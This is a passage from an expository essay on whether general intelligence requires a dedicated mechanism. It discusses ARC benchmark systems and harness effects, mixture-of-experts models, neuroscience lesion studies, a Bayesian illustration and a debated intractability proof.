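The outer loop mattered much more, mainly during training. A network trained with up to 16 passes but run with only one at test time scored over 15 points higher than a network trained with one pass. An ordinary ablation would have missed most of this effect, because it switches off the loop only after training, and the network keeps what it learned with the loop on.

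The result for the additional puzzles is harder to interpret. HRM trains on the worked examples of the puzzles it will be tested on, but not on their test answers. When ARC Prize left the 560 additional puzzles out of training, the system kept about three-quarters of its score, and ARC Prize concluded that transfer between puzzles was limited. But the 400 target puzzles could still help one another. Isaac Liao and Albert Gu built a system that trains on one puzzle at a time and scores 21%. ARC Prize guesses that HRM would do about as well if trained this way, but didn't have time to test it. If the guess is right, about ten points came from the other target puzzles and another ten from the additional ones, so transfer would account for half of the score.

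Unlike ordinary language models, HRM also can't learn a new task from examples given at test time. Its input is only the new grid and the puzzle's identifying number, so it can't attempt a puzzle whose number was missing from training. The training method works for many puzzles, but the trained network needs more training to learn a new one.

### The Tiny Recursive Model

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung simplified HRM further. Her *Tiny Recursive Model* has about 7 million parameters and replaces the two modules with a single network that repeatedly updates a draft answer and a set of working notes. It reached about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, and ARC Prize gave the paper first prize among the research papers of 2025. The model did better than HRM with no hierarchy and a quarter of the parameters, which supports the earlier analysis.

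Repeated refinement explains only part of the network's score. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) found that voting over many variants of each puzzle also contributed much of the score. The network solved nothing when they replaced the puzzle's identifying number with a blank or random one, so it has the same limitation as HRM.

The second prize went to a system closer to Chollet's proposal. It uses a language model to write candidate programs and trains the model on its own attempts, and it solved up to 52% of ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize considers the two approaches similar because the tiny networks also gradually develop a program for each task, stored in their weights instead of written as code. Very different designs can evidently get similar results if they can check and improve their answers. But most of them trained only on small grid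 puzzles, so we can learn little from them about what makes a system broad.

### Building in specialists

Another approach is to build in specialised parts. Goldfeder and colleagues expect specialists to outcompete generalists, partly by analogy with ecology, where a generalist species has traits suited to several environments but never the ideal combination for any one. They think competition will similarly eliminate AI systems that aren't good enough at the jobs that matter.

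*Mixture-of-experts* models may avoid some of this trade-off. Each layer contains several small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each word fragment to a few of them. Mixtral, which Mistral released in 2023, has eight experts per layer and uses two for each fragment, so only about 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters are active at a time. Many of the largest models now use a version of this design because it adds parameters without adding much computation.

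The name "expert" is misleading, because the experts needn't specialise in subjects. Mixtral's developers compared how its router assigned text on biology, philosophy and mathematics to experts, and found no obvious pattern by topic. The router's choices depended more on superficial features, such as indentation in computer code. In OLMoE, a later model with 64 smaller experts per layer, some experts did specialise in particular kinds of text.

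A trained network can depend heavily on a part designed for generality, even if it could have become general without that part. DeepSeek's engineers added a *shared expert*, which processes every fragment and was meant to hold knowledge used in all subjects. When they disabled it in a trained model and activated one more ordinary expert to compensate, the model's predictions became much worse. But when Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, who built OLMoE, trained models with and without a shared expert, the model that had one did no better.

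Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues built specialists into their *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, presented at ICLR in 2026. They gave each layer of a small pretrained language model four experts, for language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world, each modelled on a network in the human brain. They trained the experts on about 3,000 examples sorted by type, then the router, and finally the whole model on ordinary instructions. The experts stayed specialised, and removing the logic expert, for instance, severely reduced performance in mathematics. The model also matched or beat similar models without specialised experts on several reasoning tests.

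The design makes a model easier to understand and control, because users can switch an expert off or favour it. But the underlying model already had broad abilities from pretraining, so the experiment can't show that the experts made it general. Han and colleagues found that ordinary models develop partly specialised neurons without this design.

### Games without instructions

By 2026 the best language models had nearly solved both sets of ARC puzzles, and ARC Prize released a third test, ARC-AGI-3, made up of simple games with no instructions. Players have to work out the controls, rules and goal by trial and error. A system's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. At the launch in March 2026, every leading system scored below 1%, according to *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026).

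The table gives a selection of scores, in percent, from ARC Prize's *Results*, which includes models up to 20 November 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 97.5 | 92.5 | 7.78 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5 | 90.4 | 30.16 |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 98.5 | 95.0 | 99.95 |
| 5 November | Inkling 2 Small | 96.5 | 81.7 | 2.55 |
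| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5 | 93.8 | 97.72 |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5 | 94.2 | 99.09 |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 98.5 | 95.8 | 100.00 |

Some models that are excellent at the puzzles do very badly at the games, so the puzzles weren't a complete test of general problem solving. But within months of early 2026, some language models could cope with unfamiliar games. This doesn't show that an ordinary transformer is enough, because the leading companies don't publish their full designs and may have added something else.

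### Model or harness?

The scores in the table also depend on the *harness*, the software around a model that manages its memory, its tools and its attempts at a task. Two harnesses gave very different results for GPT-6 Astra, the flagship version of GPT-6. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets each model carry forward the notes it keeps. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between actions and uses *compaction*, which condenses a long history so that the model can continue. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at each reasoning level.

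| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter beat Astra with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness by 34 points. Oddly, within the Standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little. With reasoning off, it may have written more of its thinking in the visible notes, which the harness keeps, but ARC Prize doesn't explain the result.

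OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders explain that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest part of the history once it exceeded 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again at each move. With retained reasoning and compaction, the model scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and wrote a sixth as much text. ARC Prize replied that it uses a single standard setup to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness is better for comparing models, while OpenAI's setup is closer to how people use them.

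TNW's headline is overstated, because the same kind of memory left GPT-5.6 Sol far below Astra. Under the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol only 7.8%, so the model itself had improved greatly. OpenAI and ARC Prize tested different games, so the gains from better memory aren't strictly comparable. Neither the new model nor the better memory explains the result alone. This kind of memory contains no knowledge of any particular game, but it is useful in all of them to a model that can already make sense of them.

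Other harnesses contribute more of the solution. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists one from April 2026 with as much human intelligence built in as possible. It scored 95.3% on the public games when models in the Standard harness still scored below 1%, so most of the credit belongs to the people who built it. Another entry, from May, scored 38.1% using six agents with fixed roles, which built and revised a world model written as a runnable program. This result partly supports LeCun and Chollet, but extra machinery doesn't always help. ARC Prize reports that one prize-winning entry in a competition for smaller systems got its best score with all of its extra machinery switched off.

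Astra also made a simple symbolic world model. Its notes recorded the positions of objects and the rules of the game in a shorthand it had invented, with instructions such as "extend8 to3". Claude Opus 5 had translated games into algebra in July without being asked, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Marcus could reasonably say that this confirms the value of symbols, and he argued in 2025 that models which write and run code are partly symbolic systems. But Astra played well without a place to run code, which ARC Prize gave it only in a separate test. Symbols seem to be useful for these games, but the model didn't need a separate part to process them.

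### What sceptics still find missing

Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This is impressive by Chollet's standard of learning efficiency. But the comparison covers only experience within each game, and Astra had already learned from far more text than anyone could read. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of ordinary life.

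*Continual learning* is harder for current systems. A person gets better at a job over a year, but a model's weights normally stay the same after training. Compaction can preserve what a model learns during one long task, but a model that restarts without its notes has to learn everything again. Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead Google's Gemini programme, said in 2026 that the ability to learn from experience was still missing, according to The Decoder. Retraining a model after each new experience is expensive and risks catastrophic forgetting.

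A part designed for memory might help machines learn new things without losing old knowledge. In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the brain needs two learning systems, a hippocampus that records new events quickly and a cortex that absorbs them slowly, because rapid changes would overwrite old knowledge. Google's Titans design, from around the end of 2024, similarly adds a memory module whose weights keep changing while the network is in use. But better notes, or cheaper retraining of the whole network, might work as well. And even if such a memory is essential to learning over many years, it may not be what lets a system solve an unfamiliar puzzle today, as Molaison's normal IQ after his operation suggests.

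Sceptics also point to physical skill, which LeCun considers a natural use for world models. In 2025 he and others at Meta trained a model called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video to predict what happens next. After further training on 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan how a robot arm should pick up and move objects in laboratories where it hadn't trained.

General models are also getting better at controlling robots. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 27.6% for the previous version, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. It did better than most systems built specifically to control robots, which Goldfeder and colleagues would not have predicted. However, these are Anthropic's own claims, and they only cover a simulation.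 On real Mercedes-Benz production lines, Google's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts with a 96% success rate, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, though sorting parts is a much narrower task than tidying an unfamiliar kitchen.

None of these robot results isolates the effect of a world model, because the systems differ in their data, size and training. LeCun's claim needs the same controlled test as the others. Researchers would have to train two systems on the same video and robot recordings, one with a separate world model and one without, and measure how much practice each needs to learn a new physical task.

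## What follows if no mechanism has been located?

Researchers have found parts of brains and networks that matter for many tasks, but none that clearly qualifies as a dedicated component for generality. Someone might conclude that general machines are out of reach. The argument would go like this:

1. A general system needs a special mechanism that makes it general.
2. Nobody has found such a mechanism.
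3. So nobody can build a general system.

If "mechanism" means any cause of generality, step 1 is true, since something must explain why people can learn both grammar and arithmetic. But that cause could be spread over the whole system or lie in what the system learned, in which case searching for a special part would be the wrong way to find it. If "mechanism" means a dedicated component, step 1 is a much stronger claim, and nobody has established it. Engineers have trained networks with fairly broad abilities without deliberately adding such a component, and comparisons of architectures haven't shown that it is necessary.

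Step 2 is roughly true of dedicated components, although the multiple-demand network and function-vector heads are still candidates. But the argument fails whether or not such a component exists. If human brains have none, people are general without one, and step 1 is false. If brains do have one that researchers have missed, evolution produced it without anyone locating it first. To reach the conclusion, we would also have to assume that people can build only what they have already found.

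### A failed search in numbers

A failed search is still evidence, and invented numbers can show what it supports. Suppose we start with a probability of 0.5 that generality needs a dedicated component and that brains contain one. If the component exists, researchers find it with probability 0.6. If it doesn't, they still report one with probability 0.1, perhaps because they mistake a region that responds to difficulty for the source of generality.

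| | Search reports a component | Search fails |
|---|---|---|
| Component exists | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 |
| No component | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 |

The probability that a search fails is 0.65, and the probability that the component exists and the search still fails is 0.20. After a failed search, the probability that the component exists is therefore 0.20/0.65, or about 0.31.

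Suppose that engineers have a 0.4 probability of building a general system if it needs a dedicated component and 0.7 if it doesn't. Before the search, their chance of success is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.55. After a failed search, it is 0.31 × 0.4 + 0.69 × 0.7, or about 0.61. Their chance rises because the failed search makes it less likely that the system needs a dedicated component, which is the harder case.

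This calculation assumes that the 0.4 doesn't depend on the search, but engineers might want to copy the component from the brain. Suppose that, if a component is needed, engineers have a 0.6 chance of success when researchers have found it and a 0.1 chance when they haven't. The average is still 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.4, so the overall chance starts at 0.55 as before. After a failed search, it falls to 0.31 × 0.1 + 0.69 × 0.7, or about 0.52. With these numbers, a failed search lowers the overall chance whenever the chance of building a needed component without first finding it is below about 0.21.

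The result also reverses if a system without a dedicated component is harder to build. This could be the case if human generality depends on thousands of separately evolved abilities and engineers would have to reproduce most of them. If we swap the two chances of success, to 0.7 with a component and 0.4 without, a failed search lowers the overall chance from 0.55 to 0.49.

None of these versions comes close to showing that general systems can't be built. Even if engineers had no chance of building a needed component that nobody had found, their overall chance of building a general system after a failed search would be 0.48. The failed search itself changes little here. People disagree mostly about how hard the two kinds of system are to build, which we can't learn directly by searching brains.

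### Why searches fail

The example also works only if a search usually finds a component that exists. The American psychologist Karl Lashley spent about thirty years looking for where rats store what they learn. He trained them in mazes, removed pieces of cortex and counted their errors. In his 1929 results, the number of errors depended much more on how much cortex he had removed than on where. In 1950 he joked that his evidence seemed to show that learning was impossible. Since rats do learn, he had to conclude that something was wrong with his picture of how memory was stored.

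Lashley probably failed to localise learning partly because he used a maze. A rat can find its way by sight, smell, touch and the feel of its own movements, so damage almost anywhere removes some useful information, and greater damage removes more. Lashley also concentrated on the cortex. In the 1980s, Richard Thompson and colleagues taught rabbits to blink at a tone that came before a puff of air, and found that a tiny lesion in the cerebellum abolished the learned blink. So at least one simple kind of learning depends on a small, specific place. Tests of general intelligence resemble the maze more than the blink, so failing to localise what they measure is weaker evidence against a local mechanism than the same failure would be for a simple reflex.

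Another reason is *degeneracy*, which means that structurally different parts can do the same job. A person can read the word "cat" aloud by sounding out the letters or by recognising the whole word, so she may still be able to read it after losing one of these routes. Suppose that each route depends on its own region and that strokes damage each region in 10% of patients, independently. Only 1% will have damage to both, so a study of 200 patients would include about two who had lost the ability, and researchers could easily dismiss them as exceptions.

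Individuals may also do the same thing in different ways. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a small circuit that controls movements of a lobster's stomach. Hundreds of thousands produced a realistic rhythm, including some whose connection strengths were very different from one another. If human brains vary like this, researchers who average over many people could miss the mechanism that each person has.

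### Different systems, same ability

In the 1960s the philosopher Hilary Putnam made a similar point about different kinds of system. He argued that pain can't be identical to a particular state of the human brain, because an octopus might feel pain with a very different nervous system. On this view, mental states are *multiply realisable*. Fodor extended the argument to other sciences in 1974. Coins, banknotes and cheques all count as money, but they have no physical property in common that would explain the laws of economics.

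van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, use sorting as an example. One way to sort a list is to keep swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order, and another is to insert each item into its correct place. Brains, computers, water pipes or groups of people could carry out either method. Someone who sees only the sorted list can't tell which method produced it or what carried it out.

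If general intelligence is multiply realisable, a machine might be general without anything like the multiple-demand network. Finding a dedicated component in the brain also wouldn't show that every general system needs one.

The philosophers William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale objected in 1999 that people who make such arguments describe brains in much more detail than mental states. We can count people and octopuses as sharing the mental state of pain only if we ignore many differences between their pains. If we ignored as many differences between their brains, we might count those as the same too. This objection is a good reason to specify which kind of generality we mean. A person and a language model may both have a broad range of skills but need very different amounts of experience to learn one, so it isn't clear that they have the same ability realised in two ways. It's also possible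 that few designs work for demanding tasks. The eyes of octopuses and humans evolved separately, yet both use a lens to focus an image onto a sheet of light-sensitive cells.

The search for a mechanism may also have limits. Herzog, Doerig and Sachse (2023) argue in *Why computational complexity may set impenetrable barriers for epistemic reductionism* that, under certain conditions, a system can be too complex for anyone to explain its abilities in terms of its parts, even if it is entirely physical. Ozkirli (2025) extends this work in *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain behaviour mapping* to argue that we should expect robust links between brain measures and behaviour to be rare. It is hard to know whether brains meet the conditions, and many failed searches have simpler explanations, such as small samples.

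### Searching a chip that engineers understand

A method for searching the brain is hard to judge when nobody knows what it should find. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore applied neuroscientists' methods to the MOS 6502, the Apple I computer's processor, which engineers understand completely. The chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, switches on the circuits that carry it out, and moves on to the next. Jonas and Kording had a full map of its 3,510 transistors, which act as electrical switches, and could simulate the chip accurately enough to run video games.

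"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" disabled each transistor in a simulated chip in turn and checked whether the chip could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling any one of the other 385 stopped one or two games. These 385 belong to circuits for simple operations such as addition, which one game needed at that point and another didn't, but a researcher who knew nothing about computers might conclude that some of them were "Donkey Kong transistors".

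The 1,560 transistors that every game needed, 44% of the chip's total, could be just as misleading. Being necessary for every game doesn't make a transistor a source of the chip's generality, since it might only carry the clock signal that keeps the circuits in step. The chip is general because it can fetch and carry out the instructions of any program that fits in its memory, and that can't be learned from a list of fatal lesions.

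Other methods did little better. The activity of a few transistors closely followed the brightness of the last pixel displayed, although none of them directly helped set it. A statistical test for influence between regions found some real connections, but when the chip ran Pitfall, it missed the influence of the accumulator, which stores results, on the chip's other registers.

Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too freely from a processor to a brain, which is noisier, far more complex and able to reorganise after damage. They also tested the chip only as it started up, and think lesions would have told them more if the chip had been repeating a single operation. Researchers who study patients usually compare tasks that differ in a few specific ways, which gives them better evidence than testing whether a game such as Donkey Kong starts.

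Still, these methods missed the central mechanism of a chip with only a few thousand parts, so a 0.6 chance of finding a component in a brain looks optimistic. If the chance is 0.2, a failed search only lowers the probability that the component exists from 0.5 to 0.47.

### Building without an explanation

The chip study also suggests that people can build a system before they can explain it. The transistor map was enough to reproduce the chip's behaviour exactly, even though the analyses failed to explain how the chip worked.

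Serpico and Frixione distinguish between *emulating* human intelligence, or reproducing its behaviour by any method, and *simulating* it, or reproducing the underlying mechanisms as well. Only simulation requires knowledge of how the brain works. They describe a disagreement about how closely to follow biology. Stan Franklin and colleagues think copying the brain is a valuable strategy because brains are the only working examples of such flexible control. Wang replies that computers and people differ fundamentally, so engineers need a specific reason for each feature they copy.

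Evolution works without an explanation of the mechanism, because animals that cope better with their surroundings leave more descendants, whatever makes them cope better. Training a neural network is similar, because the procedure changes the weights in whatever way reduces the error. OpenAI showed in 2020 that GPT-3 was capable of in-context learning, two years before Olsson and her co-authors published their account of induction heads. Nobody had to design those heads before the networks could use them. Alan Turing anticipated this in 1950, when he wrote that the teacher of a learning machine would often know very little about what was happening inside it.

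Training can select only for what someone measures. A system trained to score well on a fixed set of tests may become good at those tests and little else. Evolution didn't select directly for general intelligence either, and it took hundreds of millions of years and an enormous number of animals to produce it. Evolution shows that selection can produce general intelligence without anyone understanding how it works, but it is only weak evidence of how much computation engineers would need to do the same.

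### Is learning to be human-like intractable?

Human brains show that general intelligence is physically possible, but not that anyone can produce it with present methods in a reasonable time. van Rooij and colleagues stress this distinction and claim to have proved that building a human-like system by machine learning is *intractable*, meaning that the time needed grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. For a problem of size 100, a computer running a billion steps a second would finish a method that takes n³ steps in a thousandth of a second, but would need about 40 trillion years for one that takes 2ⁿ steps.

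The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who collects pairs of situations and human behaviours. She can collect error-free data freely and use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program, within a length limit, that behaves in a human-like way slightly more often than chance. If people might do either of two things in a situation where eight are possible, guessing succeeds 25% of the time, and her program has to do only a little better. Van Rooij and colleagues even grant that a suitable program exists.

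They then use a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, in which each item of data is a string of zeros and ones with a label of 0 or 1. Either some short, efficient program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The problem is to say which. Shuichi Hirahara's work in 2022 implies that this is intractable, on the usual assumption that a large class of famously hard problems has no fast solution. The rest of the proof works by contradiction:

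1. Suppose there is a fast method for solving Ingenia's problem.
2. Give it data from Perfect-vs-Chance, with the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
3. Test the program it produces on new data, repeating the process several times and keeping the best program.
4. If the best program does better than chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

A fast method for Ingenia's problem would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is thought to be impossible, so there can be no such method. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system produced in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that resembles people only in undemanding tests. They add that learning human abilities one at a time wouldn't help, because quickly learning the pieces and combining them would be a fast way to learn the whole.

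### Guerzhoy's reply

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that the proof changes the problem halfway through. Ingenia's data are at first samples of human behaviour, but in step 2 they are samples from almost any source that a computer could imitate efficiently. A method might work well on human behaviour and fail on Perfect-vs-Chance without contradiction. The proof does show that no fast method can learn from every such source, but computer scientists already knew that some functions are easy to compute and hard to learn.

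The same reasoning would also rule out learning tasks that machines can already do. If we replace human behaviour with the labels of the ImageNet photographs, every step of the proof is unchanged, yet networks have learned to classify those photographs since 2012. The proof would even apply to sorting pictures into bright and dark ones. These tasks are learnable because their data have structure. Human behaviour has structure too, since a person playing chess follows the rules of chess. A learner with a suitable inductive bias could use that structure.

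Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive against the proof as it stands. The mistake resembles the misuse of the no-free-lunch theorem against general intelligence. Children also count against the claim, because they learn to behave like other people from limited experience. Evolution has prepared their brains for this, so they don't show that engineers can find an equally good starting point, but they do suggest that human behaviour is learnable for the right kind of learner.

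Language models also seem to have met Ingenia's very low standard for one kind of behaviour, because they predict the next word of human writing far better than chance. This counts against van Rooij and colleagues' claim that existing systems fail to meet even this standard. It doesn't strictly refute the theorem, which concerns how the difficulty grows as situations become more complex.

Someone might try to repair the proof by finding unlearnable functions within human behaviour. With enough paper, a person can follow a procedure whose results look random to anyone who doesn't know it, such as encrypting a message with a secret key. Guerzhoy replies that people usually write down intermediate steps, which makes learning easier, and that code probably already exists for most procedures complex enough to cause this difficulty. If the data leave out the key, nobody could learn to predict the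 encrypted message, but a system doesn't have to guess secret keys to be general.

Even a repaired proof would apply only to producing human-like behaviour from data about human behaviour. It would not cover a machine that learns a wide range of tasks but makes quite different mistakes from people, or one that learns from the results of its own actions.

Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved the opposite. Engineers may never find an inductive bias that lets a machine learn everything people can. Van Rooij and colleagues are also right that anyone who calls human-level AI inevitable needs to give some reason, beyond the existence of brains, to think that a practical method exists.

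### Finding a mechanism without being able to copy it

Even if researchers located a component in the brain that made people general, engineers might be unable to copy it. Neuroscientists have known since Molaison's operation that the hippocampus is essential for remembering new facts, but machines still struggle with continual learning. Researchers can know where the brain does something without knowing what the neurons there compute or what they depend on in the rest of the brain.

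A complete wiring map may not be enough either. Researchers published a nearly complete map of the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986, but for decades nobody could reproduce the worm's full range of behaviour from it. Jonas and Kording could simulate their chip from its map because they knew exactly how a transistor responds to its inputs. Neurons vary far more than transistors, and a map of their connections doesn't show how strongly each one responds or how it changes with experience.

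A component may also work only in the system that produced it. An attention head reads and writes lists of numbers whose meaning depends on the rest of the network, so it would probably be useless in a network that had learned a different code. If a brain region became general through years of varied experience, engineers would also have to reproduce that experience, or at least its effects. In the Bayesian example, the engineers' chance of success was only 0.6 even after researchers had found a needed component.

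### One procedure or many skills?

A related dispute is whether general intelligence is *compact*, meaning that a single fairly simple procedure works well across most real problems, or an assembly of many separate skills. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, and the economist Robin Hanson debated a version of this in 2008. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights could make a machine much better at almost everything. Hanson expected progress to come mostly from many smaller improvements, because he thought competence depends on a lot of specific knowledge.

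The comparison with chimpanzees is probably the best argument for compactness. Human brains are about three times as large as theirs and have broadly the same parts, yet people learn law, navigation and calculus, none of which our ancestors evolved to do. Evolution is unlikely to have added a separate ability for each. More probably, a limited set of changes helped with problems that all these fields share, even if the shared problems aren't obvious. Cooking a large meal and building a ship, for example, both require people to break a long job into stages and correct mistakes along the way.

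Defenders of the assembly view can reply that no individual invented all this. Calculus took many generations to develop, and a student can now learn it in a year or two because other people wrote it down. Much of a modern adult's breadth comes from an inherited collection of specific methods. Practice at one skill also rarely improves very different ones, which would be surprising if a single procedure underlay all these skills and practice improved that procedure.

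An intermediate view is that people have a general way of learning that produces specialised skills. The three views make different predictions.

| View | Effect of practising one skill on the others | What a new domain requires |
|---|---|---|
| One procedure does everything | They improve too | Little new learning |
| Separate skills | Almost none | A new skill, built from scratch |
| A general learner that produces specialised skills | Usually small | Training, which a better learner shortens |

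The human evidence fits the intermediate view best. For instance, the brain area specialised for written words develops as people learn to read. Artificial networks are harder to classify, because training them on mathematics sometimes improves other kinds of reasoning and sometimes harms them.

Part of the disagreement is about whether we are describing the learner before or after it has learned. A programmer can write the code to train a small language model in a few hundred lines, but the largest trained networks have hundreds of billions of weights or more. The human genome has about three billion letters, or at most six billion bits of information, while an adult brain has something like 100 trillion connections, so the genome can't specify them one by one. The starting instructions can therefore be short even if learning produces an enormous collection of specific knowledge.

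Failing to locate a mechanism doesn't settle how much engineers could gain by improving the training procedure. If Yudkowsky is right, a better procedure should help in many domains at once. If Hanson is right, engineers will still spend most of their effort supplying knowledge for each domain. To compare these predictions, researchers could improve the training procedure, keep the data and computation fixed, and count how many unrelated domains benefit. They probably won't find the improvement in any one part of the network, because even a very simple learning rule can act on every connection.
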